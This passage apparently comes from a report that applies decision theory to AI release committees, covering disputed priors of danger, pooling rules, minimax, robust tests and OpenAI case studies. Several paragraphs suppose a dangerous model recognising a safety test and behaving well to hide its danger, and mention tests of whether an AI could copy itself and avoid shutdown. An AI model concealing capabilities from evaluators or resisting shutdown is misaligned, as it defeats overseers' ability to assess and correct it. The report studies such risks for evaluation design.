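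Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even if no calculation can completely rule out a disaster. When there is no plausible way for an action to destroy the world, they say, not acting seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel out for a model that could plausibly help someone make a pathogen, because holding it back carries no comparable risk of causing that harm.

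They also apply the argument to themselves. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

A second argument helps most if it doesn't depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used this approach. The first argument was that black holes would decay, and the second was that any stable ones would probably keep an electric charge. The third was that if black holes could be both stable and neutral, those that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

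Independent checks seem to be rare in AI safety research. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. With a sample this small, the true share could be as high as 28%, and only one person coded the papers.

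## When the prior probability of danger is disputed

Suppose two members of a release committee agree on the test and on a K of 50. The sceptic thinks 0.1% of models of this kind are dangerous, and the worried member thinks 20% are. The likelihood-ratio threshold is 999/50, or about 20, for the sceptic and 4/50, or 0.08, for the worried member.

Without a test, they would disagree about every model, because the action probability of 1.96% lies between their priors. A test limits their disagreement to likelihood ratios between 0.08 and 20. Both raise the alarm above 20, and both pass the model below 0.08. On a test with a separation d' of 2, the disputed range corresponds to scores from −0.26 to 2.50, which include 60% of safe models and 68% of dangerous ones.

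The two thresholds differ by a factor of 250, the ratio of the members' prior odds. Changing K moves both thresholds but leaves this factor the same. If K were 5,000, the thresholds would be 0.2 and 0.0008, and both members would hold back an untested model. Better evidence reduces the number of disputed cases. Four independent tests with a separation of 2 have a combined separation of 4, so only 8% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones fall in the zone. A committee that can't agree on a prior may therefore gain more from better tests than from further argument.

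### What people estimate

Most published estimates concern AI as a whole, not a particular system. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers about the probability that future advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That year's survey used three versions of the question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% or 10% for each.

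AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About half the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts looked for researchers.

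For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately recruited people who disagreed. In 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions. By the end of the project, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Their odds differed by a factor of about 200, close to the committee's factor of 250.

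More recent forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the probability that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert forecast was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Some people at AI companies give much higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the probability of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, with no stated time limit. It also lists a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years if there is no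 regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Others reject numerical estimates of the probability of danger altogether. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Her objection is strongest against a forecast for the whole century, which nobody can check in time for it to be useful. It is weaker against the claim that a given model meets a stated harm criterion, since a developer can test for many dangerous abilities.

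### From a century to a single system

A developer can't use the probability of a catastrophe this century as its prior for one model. Suppose that n models of some kind will be released, that a share q of them are dangerous, and that each dangerous one has a probability r of causing the catastrophe. If the models are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q × r)ⁿ

Someone who puts this at 10% might expect 1,000 models and think that a dangerous one has a 1-in-10 chance of causing the catastrophe, in which case q is about 0.1%. Someone else with the same answer might expect 50 models and a 1-in-100 chance, which makes q about 21%. The same survey answer is therefore compatible with both the sceptic's prior and the worried member's.

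The definition of harm also has to match. The experts in the 2026 survey gave a 62% probability that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the population by the same date, they gave 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged each of 24 risks, including inequality and environmental harm, more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. If the risks were independent, the probability of at least one such outcome would be above 70%. Either "catastrophic" meant something much milder than in the other surveys, the risks overlap heavily, or the answers are inconsistent.

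Rosenberg and colleagues also asked their two groups about a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The median probabilities were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about when AI will become powerful enough to do such harm. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. For a developer, the relevant considerations are how long the model will be in use and what it can do now.

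Forecasts for the century also take precautions into account. A forecaster may give a low probability because they expect developers to catch most dangerous models before release. If developers catch 90% of them, a given rate of harm from released models implies about ten times as many dangerous models among those up for testing as among those released. Someone who skips the test because the forecast is low would then remove one of the precautions that the forecast relied on.

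Finally, a catastrophe might result from many systems acting together, none of which meets the criterion for danger on its own. Translating the forecast into a prior for one system would require estimating how much of the risk comes from single systems, how many there will be, how their danger depends on their abilities, and what safeguards the forecast assumes. It is probably easier to give experts a description of the model and the harm criterion, and ask them for a probability before they see the test results.

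### Pooling the estimates

If the committee members still disagree after such an exercise, they can average their probabilities. The average of 0.1% and 20% is 10.05%, which gives a likelihood-ratio threshold of 0.18 and a cutoff of 0.14. They can instead average the logarithms of their odds, which gives odds of 1 to 63 (a probability of 1.6%) and a cutoff of 1.12. The first method holds back 44% of safe models and the second 13%. Without a test, the committee would hold the model under the first method and release it under the second, because the action probability lies between 1.6% and 10.05%.

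Averaging the probabilities is right if the committee thinks each member is equally likely to have the correct base rate. The prior probability that a model is dangerous is then the average of 0.1% and 20%, which is 10.05%. But the result depends on whether the members average before or after the test. If the test gives a likelihood ratio of 0.17, averaging before it gives a 1.86% probability of danger, so the committee passes the model, whereas averaging the members' posterior probabilities gives 2.05%, so the committee holds it back. Averaging before the test is correct under the committee's assumption, because the test result is also evidence about which member was right, and averaging the posteriors equally ignores that.

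Averaging log odds avoids this problem. Evidence with an agreed likelihood ratio adds the same amount to every member's log odds, so averaging before or after updating gives the same result. But extreme opinions have a large influence. If the sceptic lowers their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the average of the probabilities hardly changes, but the probability given by averaging log odds falls to 0.16% and the likelihood-ratio threshold rises from 1.3 to 12.6. A member completely certain that the model is safe would have a veto over any hold. Averaging probabilities gives more influence to people with high estimates, so a worried member can exaggerate to get a hold.

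With more members, a majority vote limits both kinds of influence. If everyone agrees on K and on the likelihood ratio, a majority votes to raise the alarm exactly when that ratio exceeds the threshold of the member with the median prior, so making an extreme prior more extreme has no effect.

The result of any pooling method depends on who takes part. When a group averages its members' log odds, the threshold is 6.6 with four sceptics and one worried member, but 0.24 with one sceptic and four worried members. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend, though the wording had also changed and more than two years had passed.

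A committee can reduce this problem by choosing its experts before it knows their estimates, or by giving more weight to people who have predicted well. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, offers a partial test of the second idea. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall.

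The experts predicted AI progress more accurately, although both groups underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
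| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

Multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 17 to 1. But the three benchmarks all measured language models' progress over the same period, so they are far from independent evidence. Predicting benchmark scores well also doesn't show an ability to predict which models will be dangerous. These results are a reason to give the experts more weight on how capable AI will become, but only a weak reason to adopt their estimates of danger.

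### Minimax

A committee can also do without a prior. MIT's *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015), a set of notes for a statistics course, suggests that one might minimise the larger of two risks, the expected cost if one hypothesis is true and the expected cost if the other is. This is the minimax rule. In the worked example, the risk is the false-alarm rate if the model is safe, and 50 times the miss rate if it is dangerous. Lowering the cutoff raises the first risk and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x, this requires

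1 − Φ(cutoff) = 50 × Φ(cutoff − 2)

The solution is a cutoff of about −0.26, which holds back 60% of safe models and misses 1.2% of dangerous ones. The expected loss is therefore 0.60 whether a model is safe or dangerous.

Because the two risks are equal, the expected cost is 0.60 per model whatever share of models is dangerous. The worst-case expected cost is higher for the policies that skip testing, at 50 per model for releasing every model and 1 for holding every model back. But if 1% of models are dangerous, the best cutoff for that share has an expected cost of only 0.22.

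Using the minimax rule is equivalent to assuming a prior of about 20%, because its cutoff of −0.26 is the best one for that prior. Expected loss is low when the prior is very low or very high, since we can then pass or hold nearly every system and rarely be wrong. It is highest at a prior in between, which statisticians call the least favourable prior, and the minimax cutoff is the best one for that prior. In this example, the least favourable prior happens to match the worried member's estimate, so using the rule settles the dispute almost entirely in that member's favour.

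The main objection is that minimax uses no evidence about the prior. Even if the committee had examined thousands of similar models and found that one in 1,000 was dangerous, the rule would still hold back 60% of the safe ones, and its expected cost would be about 15 times the lowest possible. The least favourable prior also changes with the error costs, from 50% if K is 1 to about 9% if K is 500, but an estimate of how common dangerous models are shouldn't depend on the cost of a miss.

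A defender of minimax can reply that it is a form of insurance and doesn't describe anyone's beliefs. This insurance makes most sense when an opponent can influence the base rate. For example, attackers can send a filter as many dangerous requests as they like, so its operator may want a limit on losses that holds at any base rate. The case for ignoring what is known about the prior is weaker for a release decision, because nobody chooses the share of dangerous models in order to harm a developer.

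### Ranges of priors and regret

The committee can use some of its knowledge by agreeing on a range of priors and minimising the highest expected cost within it. For a range from 0.1% to 20%, this hardly changes anything, because the range includes the least favourable prior. If the members agree that the prior is at most 5%, the rule is equivalent to using 5%, which gives a cutoff of 0.52 and holds back 30% of safe models. As long as the whole range lies below the least favourable prior, only the highest estimate in it affects the decision.

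Minimax regret takes both ends of the range into account. A cutoff's regret at a given prior is its expected cost minus the expected cost of the best cutoff for that prior. The committee chooses the cutoff whose largest regret is as small as possible. Within any range, the largest regret is at one of the ends, so the committee has to find the cutoff with equal regret at 0.1% and 20%. That cutoff is 0.47, which has a regret of 0.28 at both ends and is the best cutoff for a prior of 5.5%.

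The table compares the rules, with the expected cost per model for three possible true priors.

| Rule | Equivalent prior | Cutoff | Safe models held | Cost if 0.1% are dangerous | Cost if 1% are | Cost if 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the log odds | 1.6% | 1.12 | 13% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.99 |
| Minimax regret | 5.5% | 0.47 | 32% | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Average the probabilities | 10% | 0.14 | 44% | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
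| Minimax | 20% | −0.26 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best cutoff for the true prior | | | | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

None of the compromises does well for both members. If the sceptic is right, every compromise has a higher expected loss than releasing all models untested (0.05). If the worried member is right, averaging the log odds has about two and a half times the expected loss of holding back every model (0.80). Averaging the log odds is almost ideal if the true probability of danger is near 1%, but only because the geometric mean of the two members' estimates happens to be close to that.

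Someone has to choose the range, and the choice can be arbitrary. If a third member joins who puts the prior at 50%, the minimax-regret cutoff falls from 0.47 to 0.06 and the share of safe models held back rises from 32% to 48%, even if the new member has no better evidence than the others. Supporters of ranges can answer that a single prior is at least as arbitrary and hides the disagreement. They can also ask for a reason before including an estimate, and check whether widening the range would change the decision about the model under review. Often it would not. For example, a model with a score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 55, so anyone with a prior above 0.04% should raise the alarm.

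### Leaving some cases undecided

Imprecise probability represents a state of belief as a set of probabilities. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work on base rates allowed for probabilities with no single value, helped develop this approach. In one simple version, an option is the clear choice only if it has the lower expected cost for every prior in the set. With priors from 0.1% to 20%, the committee would raise the alarm if the likelihood ratio were above 20 and pass the model if it were below 0.08. Between those values, neither option is the clear choice.

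This describes the dispute accurately, and the undecided cases are natural candidates for review or retesting. But the zone contains most models when the separation is only 2, and the committee still needs a default for undecided cases, just as it does for cases awaiting review. Choosing that default reopens the original dispute, because holding undecided models is the same policy as using the worried member's prior, and releasing them is the same as using the sceptic's.

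A set of priors can also be too wide to learn from. If it includes every probability between 0 and 1, some prior in the set will always be extreme enough to outweigh the evidence, however many tests the developer runs, so every model stays undecided. The committee must rule out some priors before the test, so the approach still requires some judgment about the prior.

### When the likelihoods are uncertain too

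All these rules assume that everyone agrees on how dangerous and safe models score. In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber worked out a test for when the assumed curves are only approximately right. In one version of the problem, a share ε of the cases in each group may have any scores at all, and the aim is to make the worst possible risk as low as possible. The solution is to calculate the usual likelihood ratio but never let it go above an upper limit or below a lower one. When ε is the same in both groups, the upper limit c satisfies

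(1 − ε) × [P(ratio < c | S) + P(ratio ≥ c | D) / c] = 1

where the probabilities come from the assumed curves. With equal normal spreads, the lower limit is 1/c.

In the worked example, an ε of 5% limits the likelihood ratio to between 0.15 and 6.6, and an ε of 1% limits it to between 0.05 and 19. A score of 5 would normally have a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. But if 5% of safe models might have scores that nobody predicted, a score of 5 could come from one of them, so its likelihood ratio is capped at 6.6.

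The limits make the dispute about the prior much harder to resolve. With an ε of 5%, no single result is strong enough to change either member's decision, so the sceptic would release every model and the worried member would hold every model back. With an ε of 1%, a very low score could be enough for the worried member to release a model, but even the highest score would fall just short of what the sceptic would need to hold one back.

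Several tests together can overcome the limits. With an ε of 5%, two results at the upper limit have a joint ratio of 44, which is enough for the sceptic, and two at the lower limit have a joint ratio of 0.02, which is enough for the worried member. These joint ratios are correct only if the unexpected scores occur independently in the two tests, which they would not if the tests shared a blind spot.

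Huber's rule protects against the worst possible set of unexpected scores, so it may seem too cautious. It also requires a value for ε, which is hard to know. The usual rule sets ε to zero, however, and few developers could defend that value for a new kind of model. The committee can try several values and see whether its decision changes.

### Whether evidence brings the sides together

If two people agree on the likelihood ratio of every piece of evidence, the ratio of their odds never changes, so the worried member's odds will always be 250 times the sceptic's. Their probabilities still converge as evidence accumulates. After evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000, the sceptic puts the probability of danger at 91% and the worried member at 99.96%, and both raise the alarm.

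Evidence can quickly bring the sceptic and the worried member to the same decision. On average, an independent test with a separation of 2 adds 2 to the logarithm of the combined likelihood ratio if the model is dangerous and subtracts 2 if it is safe. The sceptic needs a total of 3.0 to raise the alarm, and the worried member needs −2.5 to release the model. Two tests are therefore enough on average, although chance will often make more necessary. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which events have zero probability, their predictions will almost certainly converge as they see more of the same evidence. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes.

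In practice, people who disagree about AI risk have converged very little. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. The 2023 project examined the disagreement more thoroughly. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

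Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. If the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the near future, events would soon settle the dispute, so Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

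The study also gives an example of how informative a good question was for the sceptics. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might think an event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would rise to 3.4% if it happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't, so its happening would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. It would take several independent events of that strength to close a gap of 200 to 1.

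The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence, and so about the likelihood ratios as well as the prior. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. The concerned group gave some weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but the sceptics tended to distrust them and wanted real demonstrations.

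When people also disagree about likelihood ratios, the same evidence can leave their odds further apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability that a model is dangerous at 0.1%, a worried assessor puts it at 20%, and the model then passes a safety test. The sceptic thinks a dangerous model would rarely pass, and gives the result a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The worried assessor thinks a dangerous model would recognise the test and behave well, and gives it a ratio of 0.9. The sceptic's probability falls to 0.01%, but the worried assessor's falls only to about 18%. The ratio between their odds grows from about 250 to about 2,250. If the worried assessor regarded unusually good behaviour as a sign of concealment, that assessor's probability would rise while the sceptic's fell.

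Outsiders may also be unable to work out a likelihood ratio because they can't see the evidence. In November 2026, METR published a report on Anthropic after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. METR concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mainly because of help from AI models. But Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version, saying it could help competitors. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of a rapid acceleration objected that too much was missing, and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

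Before running a test, a committee can check whether the result could settle its dispute. Each member writes down how probable a clean result would be from a dangerous model and from a safe one. If the worried member's figures are 90% and 100%, that member's likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.9, far above the 0.08 needed for release. The committee should then look for a test that both members expect dangerous models to fail, such as one that the model is less likely to recognise as a test.

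## What an adopted threshold implies about priors and costs

A developer that never states a prior or a K still has to put its threshold somewhere. If it raises the alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds L, this policy has the lowest expected cost only when

prior odds of danger × K = 1 / L

Anyone who knows L can work out which combinations of prior and cost ratio would justify it. For example, a likelihood-ratio threshold of 1, which maximizing Youden's index implies, is optimal with a K of 99 if 1% of models are dangerous, but with a K of 4 if 20% are. The threshold fixes only the product of K and the prior odds, so an outsider has to know the base rate to infer K.

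A single decision gives only a bound on K. If a developer holds back a model that it considers 20% likely to be dangerous, its K must be above 4. If it released an earlier model at 10%, and the costs were the same, K must also be below 9.

Kaivanto and Steel treat implied values as a rational reconstruction, meaning the values that would support a threshold if someone accepted them. These figures don't show what the developer was thinking, because the developer may have copied the threshold or picked a round number. But if the developer rejects every combination of prior and K that would justify the threshold, that is a reason to move it.

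Using one threshold for groups with different base rates implies a different K for each group. Kaivanto and Steel cite a finding that tuberculosis was 15 times as common in the prisons of Rio de Janeiro state as in the state's general population. A threshold that is right for the general population is also right for prisoners only if K is about 15 times lower for them. Kaivanto and Steel say that using the same threshold for prisoners can be interpreted as placing a lower value on their lives, whether or not any doctor holds that view.

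### The 5% significance level

Many scientific fields in effect require a result to be significant at the 5% level before journals will publish it. This is a false-alarm rate of 5%, where a false alarm means accepting a hypothesis that is false. If scores follow normal curves with equal spread, the cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for false hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio there is

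exp(1.645 × d' − d'² / 2)

For a separation of 2, the likelihood ratio at the 5% threshold is 3.63. The 5% level is therefore optimal only if the odds that the hypothesis is false (in this report's terms, the odds of safety) times the relative cost of a false alarm, 1/K, equal 3.63.

| Odds that the hypothesis is false | Relative cost of a false alarm that justifies 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 3.6 |
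| 2 to 1 | 1.8 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.36 |
| 36 to 1 | 0.10 |

Kaivanto and Steel use this result to examine two common criticisms of the 5% level. Some people think that most hypotheses are false and that accepting a false one is the worse mistake. If at least six hypotheses are false for each true one, and a false alarm is at least twice as bad as a miss, the product of these two ratios is at least 12. The best false-alarm rate is then at most about 1.2%, so 5% is too lenient.

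Other critics argue that the 5% level is too strict when a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as it may be when the hypothesis is that a chemical is toxic. Kaivanto and Steel reply that this argument is incomplete without a base rate. Even if a miss is ten times as bad, the 5% level is right when about 36 hypotheses are false for each true one, and too lenient when more are false.

The implied product also depends on the quality of the experiment. It is 1.36 at a separation of 0.2, rises to a maximum of 3.87 at about 1.6, and falls to 0.24 at 4. A field whose product is above 3.87 therefore can't justify the 5% level with any experiment of this kind, however large. Kaivanto and Steel accept that calculating a separate threshold for every hypothesis would be unreasonable. A convention only has to be a good enough approximation for its field, but its defenders still have to say roughly what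 base rate and costs they assume.

### Airport screening

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) gives passengers it considers low risk a faster security check. A miss means giving the faster check to someone who isn't low risk, and a false alarm means giving a low-risk passenger the standard one. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns argue that officials' current decisions rest on implicit assumptions about the tradeoff between these errors, and that those assumptions may be neither the safest nor acceptable to everyone affected. They could not calculate the assumptions because they had no data on the TSA's real risk scores.

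Inferring costs from a threshold is easy to get wrong. In the formula that Scurich and colleagues use, the threshold for granting the faster check is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, multiplied by the odds that a passenger isn't low risk. They say that a threshold of 1 is right if 25% of passengers are low risk and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. But the odds that a passenger isn't low risk are then 3 to 1, so the formula gives a threshold of 9. With those odds, a threshold of 1 would imply that a miss is a third as bad as a false alarm, so inverting the odds changes the implied cost ratio by a factor of nine.

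The TSA selects passengers for the faster check at random instead of using a fixed cutoff. Passengers whose scores indicate lower risk have a higher chance of selection, but attackers can't count on it. Scurich and colleagues calculated that, with half the passengers low risk, a cost of 1 for either error and a separation of 2, a moderate amount of randomness raises the expected cost from 0.16 to 0.30 per passenger. If attackers' behaviour were fixed, a cutoff would be at least as good for any prior and K. The policy therefore makes sense in this example only if deterring attackers is worth at least 0.14 errors per passenger.

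### Inductive risk

Philosophers have long discussed whether scientists can avoid such judgments about costs. The classic argument that they can't is called the argument from inductive risk, and Kaivanto and Steel trace it to Richard Rudner. Rudner wrote in 1953 that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. The evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought that we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgments as scientists.

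Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to others. Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought that only scientific values, such as simplicity and explanatory scope, should determine how much evidence they require. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. A scientist who has to classify an ambiguous tumour as malignant or benign risks a false positive or a false negative before anyone calculates a probability.

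Kaivanto and Steel say this debate has largely neglected base rates. In her 2009 book, Douglas mentions prior probabilities only in a footnote, where she doubts that Bayesian methods help when people dispute both the priors and the likelihoods. The base rate can matter more than the costs. In the worked example, doubling K from 50 to 100 raises the best false-alarm rate from 9% to 16%. If only one model in a million were dangerous, the best rate would be below one in 50 million for either value of K.

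Douglas's doubt is reasonable for AI, but a threshold that ignores the prior is still optimal only for certain priors.

### Could evaluators report only likelihood ratios?

An AI evaluator could go further than Jeffrey suggested and report a likelihood ratio instead of a probability of danger. A probability includes a prior, whereas a likelihood ratio leaves both the prior and K to whoever makes the decision. The sceptic and the worried member of the release committee could then both use the same report. If the evaluator reports only "pass" or "fail", it imposes its own threshold on both of them.

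To calculate the likelihood ratio, the evaluator needs to know how often safe models would get the same result. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It beat the average human score of 40%, but so did every other model in the comparison, including the much older GPT-4o. If safe models also beat the human average, doing so has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence of danger.

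Douglas's point about earlier stages also applies here. While the outside evaluator SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a single short step of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below those of an earlier model, o3. Counting such scores risks missing a real ability, but repeating the test until the scores improve risks a false alarm. To choose between these options, an evaluator needs some view of which error is worse.

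A defender of Jeffrey can answer that evaluators should publish the likelihood ratio under each reasonable choice. If the ratio is 3 with the doubtful scores and 8 without them, a developer with a threshold of 2 should raise the alarm either way, but one with a threshold of 5 has to consider which choice was right. Evaluators can't keep every value judgment out of their reports, but publishing the ratios, unlike a verdict of "pass" or "fail", shows how much each judgment matters.

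### Capability thresholds and decision thresholds

AI developers' safety policies often use "threshold" to mean a level of capability. For example, a model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. This capability threshold defines what counts as dangerous. A decision threshold is how probable it must be that a model has reached that level before the developer acts. Two developers with the same capability threshold can treat the same model differently if one requires more certainty before acting.

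The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI won't deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The word "sufficiently" leaves the decision threshold open. If a model reaches the next level, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

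### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI still released it, with extra safeguards that included refusals and a system that flags suspicious requests for expert review (Fortune, 2025). Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that releasing it without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible".

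The evidence was mixed. ChatGPT agent answered 4 of 10 very difficult biology questions that required searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. But it got none of 15 hard virology questions right, and it scored below the median PhD-level expert on a test of laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set semi-experienced users back by months.

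Another reason OpenAI gave was that its previous models were already on the cusp of High, and several small improvements could together carry a model over the threshold. Comparing each model only with the one before could miss this. If each of five releases multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.6, even though no single release looks alarming.

For illustration, suppose that holding back a safe model costs 1, holding back a dangerous one costs nothing, and releasing a dangerous one without safeguards costs K. Suppose also that the safeguards cost 0.05 because they inconvenience legitimate users. Releasing a model with safeguards is optimal only if it is better than both releasing it without them and holding it back, so the decision implies a lower and an upper limit for K. The table shows which values of K would make OpenAI's decision optimal. The priors in the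 second column assume that the test results had a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Probability of danger after the tests | Prior | K if safeguards prevent 95% of the harm | K if they prevent 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 5.3 to 1,880 | 10 to 188 |
| 5% | 1.7% | 1.1 to 360 | 2 to 36 |
| 20% | 7.7% | 0.3 to 75 | 0.5 to 7.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1 to 18 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

Someone who puts the probability at 5% and K at 20 should agree with the decision whichever safeguard figure is right. Someone who puts the probability at 20% and K at 50 should agree only if the safeguards work well, and someone with a K of 5,000 should have held the model back in every row. The lower limits are easy to satisfy because safeguards cost much less than a hold. The precaution therefore doesn't show that OpenAI thought the model was probably dangerous, or that it had an unusually high K. OpenAI used almost the same wording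 a little later when it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI based this judgment on a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. It responded with stricter security, monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent, and a pause in internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

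No finite amount of testing can completely rule out an ability, so "cannot rule out", taken literally, would apply to every model. But OpenAI had assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, so in practice the phrase must mean that the probability was above some level. If that level was 5%, the implied K is 19, and if it was 0.1%, K is 999. A high K is plausible because a false alarm would only delay some internal work, while a miss could leave a very capable hacking system poorly contained.

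Kaivanto and Steel mention an argument by Betz (2013) that scientists can avoid value judgments by building their uncertainty into their claims. "We cannot rule it out" is such a claim, and is very likely to be true. But it doesn't specify what anyone should do, so OpenAI needed a threshold once it used the claim as a reason to pause work. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) again cited only "preliminary evidence" as a reason to strengthen safeguards.

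By 1 September OpenAI had much stronger evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The model also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI then assigned Astra the Critical level.

A model without the ability could hardly produce working attacks like these. If they have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, even someone with a 1% prior should put the probability that Astra has the ability at 91%. Raising the alarm is then right for any K above 0.1, so we can infer almost nothing about OpenAI's costs from its decision to assign the level. The main remaining doubt is whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems under the definition.

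The decision to release Astra is more informative. Once OpenAI was confident about what Astra could do, the remaining uncertainty was whether the safeguards would prevent severe harm. If "dangerous" now means that the model would cause such harm despite its safeguards, releasing it counts as a pass. Release is optimal at a 1% probability of danger only if K is below 99, and at 0.1% only if K is below 999.

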